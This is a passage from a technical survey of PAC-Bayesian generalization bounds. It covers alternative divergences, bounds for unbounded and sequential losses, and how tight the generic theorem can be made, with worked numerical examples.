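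The experiment covers one dataset and one learning algorithm, and its setup suits the Rényi bound. With a uniform prior over 500 voters, neither divergence can exceed log 500 = 6.2, which is within the range where the table shows an advantage for a = 1.1. A Gaussian posterior over network weights can have a divergence in the hundreds or thousands, which would make the bound useless at that order. Bégin and colleagues concluded that the Markov step deserved attention next, and proposed replacing Markov's inequality with Chebyshev's, which uses the variance.

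### Other f-divergences

The KL and chi-squared divergences are both f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of Q from P is E_P[f(Q/P)]. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives chi-squared.

Alquier and Guedj (2016), in *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, apply Hölder's inequality directly to the gap between the two risks. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior at once,

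|p − q| ≤ ( M/δ )^(1/a′) · ( E_P[(Q/P)^a] )^(1/a),

where M is the average of |R_S(h) − R_D(h)|^a′ over samples and over predictors drawn from P. The proof needs only a finite M, so it also covers some unbounded losses and dependent data. The cost is again a power of 1/δ.

For well-behaved losses, a large a′ brings the logarithm back. Take K predictors with a uniform prior and a loss that is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ², meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. Setting a′ = 2 log(2K/δ), which the user can do in advance, Alquier and Guedj find that the predictor with the lowest empirical risk has a true risk of at most

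R_S(h) + √( 2eσ² log(2K/δ) / N ).

For losses in [0, 1], σ² = 1/4. With K = N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.120, compared with 0.070 in the Occam bound. Most of the difference comes from the factor √e.

The new divergence also changes which posterior minimises the bound. In place of the exponential weights of the Gibbs posterior, the best Q has weights proportional to

P(h) · max(0, c − R_S(h))^(a′−1),

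where c is the minimum value of the bound. Predictors with an empirical risk above c get no weight at all. Take the earlier example of 1,000 predictors, where 900 have an empirical risk of 0.50 and the other 100 have 0.10 or less. For a = 2 and losses in [0, 1], c is 0.65, and the best posterior puts 71% of its weight on the 900 worst predictors, because moving away from the prior is so expensive. Catoni's bound was 18.6% on the same data, with 94% of the weight on the best ten.

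A more systematic route uses Fenchel's inequality, xy ≤ f(x) + f*(y), where f* is the conjugate of f. Setting x = Q(h)/P(h) and y = φ(h) and averaging over P gives

E_Q[φ] ≤ D_f(Q||P) + E_P[f*(φ)].

Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, work this out for a long list of divergences and tighten some cases by using the fact that Q/P must average to 1 under P. For chi-squared, the tightened version is

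E_Q[φ] ≤ χ²(Q||P) + E_P[φ] + ¼ Var_P[φ].

To see why, write E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] as the P-average of (Q/P − 1)(φ − E_P[φ]) and use xy ≤ x² + y²/4.

All these inequalities hold for every Q with P fixed, and so do the bounds that Ohnishi and Honorio derive from them. For bounded losses, one of their chi-squared bounds has a gap of order √(log(1/δ)/N) · (χ²)^(1/4), compared with √(χ²/(Nδ)) in the earlier bound. If the loss is known only to have bounded variance, their additive bounds still contain a power of 1/δ.

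A small divergence can also give a weak bound. For φ between 0 and 1, the total variation distance TV(Q, P), which is half the P-average of |Q/P − 1|, satisfies E_Q[φ] ≤ TV(Q, P) + E_P[φ]. It never exceeds 1, even when Q has mass where P has none. But the KL proof takes φ = NΔ and later divides the divergence by N, which isn't possible here because φ must stay in [0, 1]. If φ is the gap instead, the bound never falls below TV(Q, P), however large the sample is.

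### Data-processing arguments

By the data-processing inequality, applying the same map to two distributions cannot increase the f-divergence or Rényi divergence between them. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses this to shrink the divergence term. In a network with ReLU units, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. The risks depend only on the function, so the bound can compare Q and P after a map that merges equivalent weight vectors. The theorem still covers every posterior, but the divergence between the mapped distributions is generally harder to compute.

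Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, apply data processing to a failure event instead. Let E be the set of pairs (S, h) for which h's true risk is too far above its empirical risk. If h comes from P independently of S, an ordinary single-predictor bound limits the probability of E. The operation that records only whether E occurred then relates this probability to the one under a learning algorithm that chooses h using S:

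Pr_alg(E) ≤ Pr_ind(E)^(1/a′) · exp( D_a / a′ ),

where D_a is the Rényi divergence between the two joint distributions of S and h. Guan and colleagues consider the algorithm that always returns the worst predictor. For a finite family with smallest prior weight P_min, they find that with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h satisfies

kl(R_S(h), R_D(h)) ≤ ( log(1/P_min) + a′ log(1/δ) ) / N.

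As a grows, a′ falls toward 1, and for a uniform prior the result becomes the kl version of the Occam bound. This bound lacks the log(2√N)/N term that the PAC-Bayes-kl bound includes for a point mass. With 50 predictors and δ = 0.025, as in their experiment, the numerator is 7.6 in this limit and 11.3 for the chi-squared version. The PAC-Bayes numerator is 10.6 at N = 100 and 12.0 at N = 1,600.

The Occam bound already provided this improvement, and its guarantee covers all predictors at once. Averaging it over Q and applying Jensen's inequality extends it to all posteriors, but the resulting bound contains log(1/P_min) instead of KL(Q||P), so spreading Q out does not tighten it.

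Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, develop the same idea for many more divergences. If an event has probability u under one distribution and v under another, data processing gives

v f(u/v) + (1 − v) f((1 − u)/(1 − v)) ≤ D_f,

and solving for u gives the change of measure. Earlier work often dropped the second term. For chi-squared, keeping it turns u ≤ √(v(χ² + 1)) into u ≤ v + √(v(1 − v)χ²). With v = 0.01 and χ² = 1, the limit falls from 0.141 to 0.110. Liu and colleagues show that no choice of test function that depends only on whether the event occurred can do better. For KL and chi-squared their inequalities match the best already known, and for several other divergences they are tighter.

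Their PAC-Bayes result assumes a sub-Gaussian loss. In terms of the Rényi divergence of order a, it limits the gap p − q to

√(2σ²/N) · [ D_a/a′ + log(1/δ) + log 2 + ½ log(πa′) + a′/4 ].

The dependence on δ is logarithmic even for a = 2. For a point mass on one of 1,000 predictors, with N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and losses in [0, 1], this bound is 0.19, while the chi-squared bound above is 2.24. But the divergence and log(1/δ) are outside the square root, and the KL theorem gives a tighter bound of 0.077. Liu and colleagues state the result for one fixed algorithm and measure the divergence from that algorithm's average output distribution, which the user does not normally know. Their proof can be extended to cover every posterior at once, with any prior fixed in advance. Just before it averages over samples, it reaches an inequality whose right-hand side does not contain the posterior, and applying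 Markov's inequality to that side gives the extension.

### A divergence smaller than KL

The bounds so far replace KL with a divergence that is larger or that brings a worse dependence on something else. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, prove a high-probability bound whose complexity term is never of a larger order than the usual √KL and is sometimes much smaller. It uses the Zhang-Cutkosky-Paschalidis (ZCP) divergence, which they adapted from work on online learning:

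D_ZCP(Q, P; c) = E_P[ |Q/P − 1| · √( log(1 + c²(Q/P − 1)²) ) ].

Up to logarithmic factors, this is at most of order √(KL · TV) + TV. Since TV is at most 1, √(KL · TV) is at most √KL. It is much smaller than √KL when KL is large only because a small part of Q's mass lies where P has almost none.

The proof starts by separating out the part of Q that agrees with P. Let G(h) = N(R_D(h) − R_S(h)). Then

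E_Q[G] = E_P[ (Q/P − 1) G ] + E_P[G].

The last term does not involve Q, and an ordinary concentration inequality controls it. For the first term, Kuzborskij and colleagues use xy ≤ F(x) + F*(y) with F*(y) = δ exp(y²/(4N)). The average of F(Q/P − 1) under P gives the ZCP divergence. The average of F*(G) under P is free of Q, like X_P(S) in the original proof, and they bound it with Ville's inequality, a relative of Markov's that covers all sample sizes together. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, for every N and every posterior,

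p − q ≤ ( √2 D_ZCP(Q, P; √(2N)/δ) + 2 + √( log(2√N/δ) ) ) / √N.

The new bound improves the order of growth, but its constants are large. With N = 1,000, a total failure probability of 0.05 and Q = P, it gives 0.152, while the square-root KL bound gives 0.060. If Q instead puts 10% of its mass on a predictor whose prior weight is 0.1e^(−100), KL is 9.9 and TV is 0.1. Their product is about 1, but the new bound is still looser, at 0.23 against 0.092. The new bound is tighter in more extreme cases. For example, if Q puts 1% of its mass where the prior has only 0.01e^(−20,000), KL is 200, and the new bound gives 0.24 against 0.32.

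Kuzborskij and colleagues also prove a version for the binary kl, which shrinks faster with N when the empirical risk is low. Its complexity term is the ZCP divergence times the square root of a Rényi divergence. For large N, this replaces KL with roughly KL · √TV, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the square of the first bound's complexity term is roughly KL · TV. They leave open whether either bound can be improved.

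## Replacing Markov's inequality and the binomial moment: unbounded losses and sequential data

The moment term is as replaceable as the change of measure. The binomial sum in I_Δ(N) requires independent examples, and Maurer's lemma extends it only to losses between 0 and 1. The earlier steps of the proof need neither condition, provided that P is fixed in advance. They lead to the inequality of the 2009 theorem, which has, in place of I_Δ(N), the average

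ξ = E_P E_S[ exp(NΔ(R_S(h), R_D(h))) ].

An upper limit on ξ requires an assumption about the losses, because a very rare, very large loss can raise the true risk without appearing in the sample.

### Losses dominated by a known family

The cumulant-generating function of a random variable X is Ψ(t) = log E[exp(tX)]. It grows faster when X has heavier tails, and for independent variables the functions add. Hellström and Guedj assume that the function for the loss lies below the one for a known family of distributions, with one member G_r for each possible mean r. For every predictor h with true risk r, and for every t in a stated range,

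E[exp(t · loss of h)] ≤ E[exp(tX)], with X drawn from G_r.

Normal distributions with variance σ² give the sub-Gaussian losses described earlier, and Poisson and gamma distributions give sub-Poisson and sub-gamma losses. A loss can have several valid families. For example, coin flips dominate every loss in [0, 1], and by Hoeffding's lemma, normal distributions with σ = 1/2 do too.

The generic theorem then holds with a new moment term,

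sup over r of E[ exp(NΔ(X̄, r)) ],

where X̄ is the mean of N independent draws from G_r. With coin flips this is the binomial sum again. For unbounded losses, Δ has to satisfy one more condition besides convexity, because the assumption compares only exponentials of the form exp(tX). It is enough that exp(NΔ(x, r)), as a function of x, is a sum or integral of such exponentials with positive weights.

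Each family has a matching penalty, which Hellström and Guedj show to be close to the best choice: the maximum over t of tq − Ψ_p(t), where Ψ_p belongs to G_p. For coin flips it is the binary kl. For normal distributions, Ψ_p(t) = tp + σ²t²/2, and the maximum is at t = (q − p)/σ², which gives

Δ(q, p) = (q − p)² / (2σ²).

Under G_r, the mean X̄ is normal with variance σ²/N, so NΔ(X̄, r) equals Z²/2 for a standard normal Z. The average of exp(Z²/2) is infinite, since the exponential exactly cancels the decay of the normal density. Shrinking the penalty slightly solves the problem. For s < 1, the average of exp(sZ²/2) is 1/√(1 − s), so multiplying Δ by (N − 1)/N makes the moment term √N. The theorem then gives

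|p − q| ≤ σ √( 2(KL(Q||P) + log(√N/δ)) / (N − 1) ).

In the running example, with N = 1,000, q = 0.05, a divergence of 20 and δ = 0.05, setting σ = 1/2 gives an upper bound of 16.5%, almost the same as McAllester's square-root bound. But the formula also covers unbounded losses, and for σ = 2 the gap is at most 0.46, in the units of the loss.

### When the moment term is infinite

For Poisson distributions, the matching penalty is

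Δ(q, p) = p − q + q log(q/p).

The sum of N draws from a Poisson distribution with mean r is a Poisson count with mean Nr. If we multiply its probabilities by exp(NΔ(k/N, r)), every r cancels, as it did for the binary kl, and the moment term is

Σ_{k=0}^{∞} k^k e^(−k) / k!.

Each term is the probability that a Poisson count with mean k equals k, which is about 1/√(2πk). The sum has infinitely many of these terms and diverges, whereas the binomial version ends at k = N and stays below 2√N.

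Hellström and Guedj get around this by starting from the penalty tq − Ψ_p(t) for a single fixed t, whose moment term is exactly 1. With t = −β, the Poisson case gives

p ≤ (βq + α) / (1 − e^(−β)), where α = (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ))/N.

This is the relaxation of Catoni's bound that gave 11.5% in the running example with β = 1, and it now also holds for unbounded losses.

To recover the matching penalty, they round the divergence up to a whole number k and apply a union bound that gives each k a failure probability of 6δ/(π²k²). The infinite moment term then becomes eπ²(1 + KL(Q||P))²/6, and the limit in the example is 12.7%. However, the proof uses the best value of t for each k, and this step needs more care. In the Gaussian case this value depends only on k, but in the Poisson case it also depends on the true risk of Q. That risk varies with the sample, so the union bound over k does not cover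 the choice of t. Fixing a grid of β values in advance avoids this problem. With the values 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4, the limit is 11.8%.

For gamma distributions, the average under the plain difference β(p − q) is finite for each r but grows without limit as r increases, because the spread at a fixed shape grows with the mean. Bounds of this type therefore need a cap on the mean. The matching penalty, which for shape 1 is q/p − 1 − log(q/p), seems to remove the need for a cap, but it is not jointly convex. For two equally weighted predictors, each with an empirical risk of 1 and with true risks of 4 and 16, the average penalty is 1.24, while the penalty at the average risks is 1.40. Jensen's inequality therefore fails, so the proof does not support the sub-gamma bound that Hellström and Guedj derive from this penalty.

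### Linear penalties

With a linear penalty, only one exponential average needs a limit. In their 2016 paper on Bayesian inference, Germain and colleagues use a theorem of Alquier and co-authors from the same year. For a fixed λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

p ≤ q + (1/λ) [ KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ) + ψ(λ) ],

where ψ(λ) = log E_P E_S[ exp(λ(R_D(h) − R_S(h))) ]. The theorem keeps the average over P, so it avoids a supremum over all conceivable risks.

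If the loss is sub-Gaussian with variance s², ψ(λ) is at most λ²s²/(2N). Setting λ = N adds α + s²/2 to the empirical risk, so the bound stays at least s²/2 above the empirical risk however large the sample. Germain and colleagues still want this choice because it preserves the link to the Bayesian posterior. Setting λ = √N adds (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ) + s²/2)/√N, which vanishes as N grows if the divergence grows more slowly than √N. But in the running example, with s = 1/2, λ = N adds 0.148 and λ = √N adds 0.73.

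Squared error is not sub-Gaussian even when inputs and noise are normal, so they also treat losses for which

log E[ exp(t(R_D(h) − loss of h)) ] ≤ t²s² / (2(1 − ct)) for 0 < t < 1/c.

With λ = N and c < 1, the bound becomes p ≤ q + α + s²/(2(1 − c)). They apply it to linear regression with a Gaussian prior over the weights.

The paper's definition averages the exponential over predictors drawn from P as well as over examples. The proof needs the condition to hold for each predictor separately, because ψ contains the average of an N-th power, which can be much larger than the N-th power of the average. In the regression example, a predictor with weights far from the true ones has widely varying losses, and a Gaussian prior gives some probability to weights at every distance. If each input coordinate has variance 1 and each weight has prior variance 0.01, ψ(N) is infinite when N exceeds 50,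 so the bound is vacuous. A prior confined to a bounded region of weights keeps ψ finite.

### Priors that depend on the sample

Rivasplata and colleagues leave the exponential average in the bound and assume almost nothing else. Let f(S, h) be any measurable function of a sample and a predictor, let P_S be a prior that may depend on the whole sample, and define

ξ = E_S E_{h∼P_S}[ exp f(S, h) ].

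For any fixed rule that turns S into a posterior Q_S, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_{h∼Q_S}[ f(S, h) ] ≤ KL(Q_S||P_S) + log(ξ/δ).

The sample can follow any distribution, provided ξ is finite. If f is a convex function of several quantities, Jensen's inequality moves the average inside f, as in the generic theorem. The function f need not have exactly two arguments, so a user could bound a function of the false-positive and false-negative rates together.

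The theorem moves the difficulty into ξ, because with P_S we can no longer swap the two expectations. For the prior proportional to exp(−γR_S(h)), losses in [0, 1] and f = √N(R_D(h) − R_S(h)), Rivasplata and colleagues use the stability of the prior under small changes to the sample to show that

log ξ ≤ 2(1 + 2γ/√N) + log(1 + √e).

With N = 1,000 and γ = 10, the right-hand side is 4.24, compared with 0.125 from Hoeffding's lemma for a prior that ignores the sample. At δ = 0.05, a learner who sets Q_S = P_S gets a gap of at most 0.23. Much of the increase comes from the proof technique, since Maurer's 2024 bound for the same kind of prior gives log ξ ≤ 0.33 and a gap of at most 0.105.

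For linear regression with squared error and a Gaussian prior, the average over the prior is a Gaussian integral that can be evaluated separately for each sample. This removes the need for Markov's inequality and for δ, but the result contains the covariance of the inputs under D, which the user does not know.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

All the bounds so far, except the one based on the ZCP divergence, assume that the user fixes N in advance. Someone who recomputes the bound as data arrive, and stops when it looks good enough, is choosing N after seeing the data. Replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's inequality allows this procedure.

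Nonnegative random variables M_0 = 1, M_1, M_2, ... form a supermartingale if the expected next value, given everything observed so far, is never more than the current value. An example is the wealth of a gambler who never gets favourable odds. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M_n ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the gambler stops playing on first reaching 1/δ, the expected wealth is still at most 1, so the bound follows from applying Markov's inequality to the wealth at the stopping time. Markov's inequality alone gives the same threshold, but only for one n chosen beforehand.

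Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A Unified Recipe for Deriving (Time-Uniform) PAC-Bayes Bounds*, build this into the PAC-Bayes proof:

1. For each predictor h, find a nonnegative supermartingale M_n(h) that starts at 1 and grows when the true risk of h exceeds its empirical risk.
2. Average over the prior. Since P is fixed, E_P[M_n(h)] is also a supermartingale.
3. Apply Ville's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, E_P[M_n(h)] stays below 1/δ for every n.
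4. Apply the change of measure with φ(h) = log M_n(h).

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n and every posterior Q,

E_Q[ log M_n(h) ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ).

Catoni's penalty fits the recipe unchanged. Let M_n(h) = exp(nC_β(R_n(h), R_D(h))), where R_n(h) is the empirical risk on the first n examples. Each new example multiplies M_n(h) by a factor whose mean is 1 under the zero-one loss and at most 1 for other losses in [0, 1]. Catoni's bound therefore holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, with the same δ, and the learner can change the posterior after each example. With β = 1, the limit in the running example is still 11.1%. A union bound that gave sample size n a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)) would raise it to 13.2%.

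In this bound, β stays fixed while n grows. If the empirical risk remains at 0.05, the bound cannot fall below 7.7% for β = 1, even with unlimited data, but it can fall to 5.2% for β = 0.1. A user who expects a long run should therefore cover a grid of β values. The supermartingale argument does not apply directly to the binary kl, because the mean of exp(n kl(R_n(h), R_D(h))) grows like √n and the mean of a supermartingale cannot grow. For penalties of this kind, Chugg, Wang and Ramdas use reverse submartingales, which follow the averages from larger samples back to smaller ones.

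The recipe also covers dependent data, because each factor needs a mean of at most 1 only conditionally on the past. For losses in [0, 1], Hoeffding's lemma shows that

exp( β(E[loss on example i | past] − loss on example i) − β²/8 )

has this property. The linear bound then holds with the true risk replaced by the average conditional risk, which is the expected loss on each example given the ones before it. This can be a much weaker guarantee. Recall the sample made of ten copies of one random example. After the first copy, the loss on every later copy is known, so the conditional risk nearly equals the empirical risk and the bound reveals little about fresh examples from D.

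### Linear dynamical systems

In a linear dynamical system, a matrix A determines the next state from the current one, up to noise: x_{t+1} = Ax_t + w_{t+1}. Huang and Michailidis (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, estimate A from a single short trajectory, whose states depend on one another. Their predictors are matrices, and the loss at each step is the negative log-likelihood of the next state. This loss is unbounded because it equals a multiple of the squared prediction error plus a constant.

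They assume that, given the past, the gap between expected and actual loss has a cumulant-generating function of at most λ²v/2 for every A and every λ between 0 and 1. The exponential of λ times the accumulated gap, minus λ²v/2 per step, is then a supermartingale. For a fixed λ and a trajectory of T steps, it follows with probability at least 1 − δ that

conditional risk ≤ empirical risk + (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ))/(λT) + λv/2.

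Huang and Michailidis state this for one T fixed in advance, but Ville's inequality would extend it to all T without weakening the bound. They also insert the λ that minimises the right-hand side. This λ depends on the divergence, so when Q depends on the trajectory, the step needs a grid of λ values, as with Catoni's β. The assumption on v is also strong. The squared error of a matrix far from the true one fluctuates widely, so no finite v can cover every matrix, and the prior has to be confined to a bounded set.

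They train the prior on independent trajectories from related systems. In simulations of stable 50-dimensional systems, the squared error of the estimated matrix was 0.207 with the learned prior and 24.8 with a generic one. For few-shot use, they compute Q from the first few steps of a new trajectory and apply the bound to later steps. Q is fixed before those later steps begin, so a user could take Q itself as the prior, which would make the divergence zero.

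The bounds on the matrix error are informative, but those on long-range prediction error are not. In the stable 50-dimensional systems, the bound on the matrix error averaged 0.410, about twice the actual error. The bound on the error of a simulated trajectory averaged 17.7, while the actual error was 0.026. When the largest eigenvalue of A had magnitude 4.95, so that states grew rapidly, the trajectory bound rose to 529.

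### Poisson regression

*Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* uses independent data, with directions in space in place of predictors, to bound the length of a random vector V in d dimensions. That length is the largest value of u·V over all unit vectors u, so a bound that holds for every posterior at once suits this problem.

A simpler case shows how this works. Suppose E[exp(v·V)] ≤ exp(σ²‖v‖²/2) for every v. Let P be the Gaussian centred at 0 with variance 1/d in each direction, and let Q be the same Gaussian centred at u. The divergence is d/2. Apply the change of measure and Markov's inequality to φ(v) = λv·V − λ²σ²‖v‖²/2, for which the average of exp φ(v) over V is at most 1. The average of ‖v‖² under Q is 2, so with probability at least 1 − δ, for every unit vector u,

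u·V ≤ λσ² + (d/2 + log(1/δ))/λ.

The best λ does not depend on the data, and choosing it gives ‖V‖ ≤ σ√(2d + 4 log(1/δ)). For a standard normal vector in 100 dimensions and δ = 0.05, the bound is 14.6, while the typical length is 10.

The Poisson paper proves versions for vectors and matrices whose exponential averages are bounded only for small v, a restriction that adds terms to the bound. It applies them to a model in which a count y has a Poisson distribution with mean exp(θ·x), where x is a standard normal vector and θ is unknown. The error of the maximum likelihood estimate depends on the gradient of the empirical loss at the true θ and on the loss's matrix of second derivatives, both of which are random. The matrix is an average of terms exp(θ·x)xxᵀ, which have no finite exponential average. The proof therefore treats the inputs as fixed when it bounds the gradient. For the matrix,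 it uses the fact that, with high probability, no input lies too far in the direction of θ, and then applies the PAC-Bayes inequality in the directions perpendicular to θ.

The estimate exists with high probability once N exceeds a constant multiple of d. To guarantee an excess risk of order d/N, the theorem requires a sample larger by a factor of at least exp(B²), where B is the larger of 2 and the length of θ. This factor is 55 for B = 2 and 8.9 million for B = 4. The constants are also very large, up to 10^30 in one lemma, so these results describe how the required sample grows with d and θ but cannot serve as certificates for a particular dataset.

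## How tight the theorem can be made

If we keep every step of the original proof, we can choose only the penalty function Δ. In the running example, where N = 1,000, q = 0.05, the divergence is 20 and δ = 0.05, the lowest upper limit on the true risk from the penalties tried so far is 11.1%. Foong and colleagues asked how low any convex Δ could bring the limit.

### The best penalty for a single sample

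For a fixed sample, prior and posterior, q and KL(Q||P) are known numbers. As before, let α = (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ))/N. Let p* be the largest p for which kl(q, p) ≤ α. This is the conjectured kl bound, which lacks the log(2√N) term. For every convex Δ, the limit p̄ from the generic theorem is at least p* (Foong and colleagues, Theorem 4).

As we saw earlier, p* is also the smallest limit that Catoni's bounds reach, or approach if q = 0, for these values of q and α. So no other penalty can give a smaller limit than the best of Catoni's. In the running example, p* is 11.07% and the kl bound is 11.73%.

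The proof has three steps. It uses the convex conjugate Δ*, which lets us write Δ as the supremum of the affine functions that lie below it:

Δ(q, p) = sup over a and b of { aq + bp − Δ*(a, b) }.

The first step puts a lower limit on the moment term. If we replace Δ by one of these affine functions, the moment term can only fall. With X for a binomial(N, r) error count, this gives, for all a, b and r,

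I_Δ(N) ≥ E[exp(aX + Nbr − NΔ*(a, b))] = exp(N(br − Δ*(a, b))) · (1 − r + re^a)^N.

Let A be the supremum of br − Δ*(a, b) + log(1 − r + re^a) over a, b and r. Then log I_Δ(N)/N is at least A.

The second step puts an upper limit on Δ. Setting r = p in the definition of A and adding aq to both sides gives

aq + bp − Δ*(a, b) ≤ A + aq − log(1 − p + pe^a).

With a = −β, the last two terms are Catoni's penalty C_β(q, p), which never exceeds kl(q, p). Taking the supremum over a and b on the left gives

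Δ(q, p) ≤ kl(q, p) + A.

The third step inverts the bound. If kl(q, p) ≤ α, then Δ(q, p) ≤ α + A ≤ α + log I_Δ(N)/N, so the theorem with Δ does not exclude that value of p. The largest value it allows is therefore at least p*. If Δ is raised above the kl to exclude more values of p, the moment term is at least as large as the increase.

Other penalties besides Catoni's attain the optimum. In the running example, the linear function 0.617p − 0.861q also gives 11.07%. Foong and colleagues trained a small neural network, constrained to be convex, to find the best Δ for fixed values of q and the divergence. The limits converged to p*, although some of the learned functions looked quite different from Catoni's.

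### Why p* is not itself a guarantee

The theorem requires the user to fix Δ before seeing the sample, but the optimal β depends on q and KL(Q||P), so we can prove much less about p* than its formula suggests. With δ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the kl version of the theorem shows only that p* fails with probability at most 40.3 × 0.05, which is more than 1. To get 95% confidence from the same formula, the user has to set δ to 0.05/40.3, or about 0.0012.

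In some special cases p* is a valid bound. If Q = P, it reduces to a standard bound for a predictor fixed in advance. If the family is countable and Q is a point mass, it is the kl version of the Occam bound. It also holds for every posterior with no training errors under the zero-one loss. The proof of this last case uses the average over P of a quantity that equals (1 − R_D(h))^(−N) if h makes no errors on S and 0 otherwise. This average has mean at most 1 over samples, because a predictor with true risk r makes no errors with probability (1 − r)^N. Markov's inequality, the change of measure and Jensen's inequality then give −log(1 − p) ≤ α. With N = 1,000, a divergence of 20 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 2.27%, compared with 2.68% from the kl bound. The difficult case is a posterior that is spread out, differs from the prior and makes some errors.

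### Penalties fixed before the sample arrives

The inequality p̄ ≥ p* holds on every sample, so it also holds on average. Corollary 3 of Foong and colleagues states that, for any data distribution, prior and learning algorithm, and any Δ fixed in advance,

E[p̄] ≥ E[p*].

Here p̄ is a valid bound, and the average of p* is a lower bound on its expected value. A user can compute both, and if they are close, no other penalty function would have given a much better bound on average. In the running example, a better Δ could lower the kl bound by at most 0.7 percentage points. The possible gain is larger for small samples. With N = 30, δ = 0.1, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a divergence of 1, p* is 16.1% and the kl bound is 23.2%.

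The Catoni bound must use a single value of β for all samples, so even with the best β it may no longer be optimal when q and the divergence vary from sample to sample. Suppose N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and that half of the samples give q = 0.4 and a divergence of 1, while the other half give q = 0 and a divergence of 20. The best single β is about 0.47 and gives an average limit of 26.3%. The kl bound averages 24.5%, and the floor is 23.3%.

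Foong and colleagues make the same point with an example in which N = 30, δ = 0.1, q is always 1/2 and the divergence is 1 or 100 with equal probability. They report average limits of 94.3% for the best Catoni bound and 83.6% for the kl bound, but both figures need correcting. The second is impossible because it is below the floor of 86.1%, and their own formula gives 88.7%. The first includes a limit above 100%. If we cap the limits at 100%, a smaller β lowers Catoni's average to about 86.1%, so Catoni's bound is tighter on average than the kl bound in this example.

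Their numerical experiments suggest that a flexible Δ can come very close to the floor when there are only two possible pairs of q and divergence. With three pairs, training became unstable. They list several possible causes, including too small a network, too high a learning rate, and the possibility that no Δ reaches the floor.

In fact no single Δ can reach the floor for every q and every divergence. That would require equality in Δ(q, p) ≤ kl(q, p) + log I_Δ(N)/N at p = p*. As the divergence varies, p* takes every value above q for which kl(q, p) is at least log(1/δ)/N. When r is close to 1, this includes every pair (k/N, r) with k < N, so the binomial sum for Δ at r would be at least

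I_Δ(N) · (I_kl(N) − 1).

At N = 1,000 this is about 39 times I_Δ(N), which is a contradiction because I_Δ(N) is by definition the supremum of these sums.

### The best penalty for unbounded losses

Hellström and Guedj extend the optimality result to the unbounded losses described earlier, which are dominated by a known family of distributions. The penalty that matches the family is called the Cramér function, which also describes how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink. Hellström and Guedj show that no admissible Δ gives a tighter bound than the Cramér function would if its moment term were 1. For coin flips, the Cramér function is the binary kl, so this recovers the result for losses in [0, 1]. More generally, for the normal, Poisson and other natural exponential families, the Cramér function is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the members with means q and p.

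For normal distributions with σ = 1/2, the floor in the running example is 15.7%, and the valid bound derived earlier gives 16.5%. For Poisson distributions, the floor is 11.4%, and the valid bound with β = 1 fixed in advance gives 11.5%, so it can be improved only slightly.

In the normal and Laplace families, changing the mean shifts the distribution without changing its spread. Hellström and Guedj also show that for these families, the best linear penalty gives exactly the same limit as the Cramér function in bounds on the average over samples. The version of the floor for averages is a valid bound because the best t, like β in the earlier bounds in expectation, no longer depends on the sample.

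### Comparison with a test set

Most practitioners certify a predictor by holding out a test set. Suppose a predictor h, chosen without looking at M test examples, makes k errors on them. Under the zero-one loss, k is binomial, which leads directly to the binomial tail bound:

R_D(h) ≤ the largest p for which a binomial(M, p) count is at most k with probability at least δ.

The Chernoff bound is simpler but looser. With probability at least 1 − δ,

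kl(k/M, R_D(h)) ≤ log(1/δ) / M.

By the Chernoff bound, when the error rate p is above k/M, the probability of k or fewer errors on M examples is at most exp(−M kl(k/M, p)). This exponential overestimates the probability. With one error on 18 examples and δ = 0.1, the exponential equals δ at p = 0.244, which is the Chernoff limit. The actual probability of at most one error at that p is only 0.044, less than half of δ.

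When Q = P, a PAC-Bayes bound also acts as a test-set bound that uses all N examples as the test set. The table compares the limits in two cases, using the kl bound with 2√N.

| Bound | 1 error in 18, δ = 0.1 | 50 errors in 1,000, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial tail | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| Chernoff | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| PAC-Bayes-kl with Q = P | 34.7% | 8.0% |

When Q = P, p* equals the Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial tail test-set bound is lower whenever the predictor gets some examples right and some wrong, so the generic theorem cannot match it in those cases for any choice of Δ. The two test-set bounds are equal when the predictor makes no errors.

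A PAC-Bayes bound has to make up for this disadvantage by using all the data for training. Whether this is enough depends on how much worse the predictor would be if some examples were held out for testing, so very small samples favour PAC-Bayes most.

### An experiment with 30 and 60 examples

Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial binary classification tasks with one-dimensional inputs distributed uniformly between −2 and 2. For each task they drew a smooth random function from a Gaussian process and used its sign as the label. The two classes were roughly balanced, and each dataset had 30 or 60 examples.

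To find out how tight each PAC-Bayes bound could be under ideal conditions, they trained neural networks for that bound on 80,000 tasks. The networks turned a dataset into a Gaussian posterior over linear classifiers with learned features. Where the bound allowed it, they also learned β or a convex function Δ. They then froze the networks and evaluated the bounds on 1,024 new tasks with δ = 0.1. The bounds remained valid on these tasks because the penalty functions had been learned from other tasks. Finally, they adjusted each posterior by minimising its bound on the new task's dataset, which the theorem permits.

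They also let the prior depend on a proportion of each dataset, from 0 to 0.8. For comparison, they trained another learner to have low error on a test set, using the same range of splits. This learner became almost deterministic, so they replaced its randomised predictor with a deterministic one and applied the binomial tail bound.

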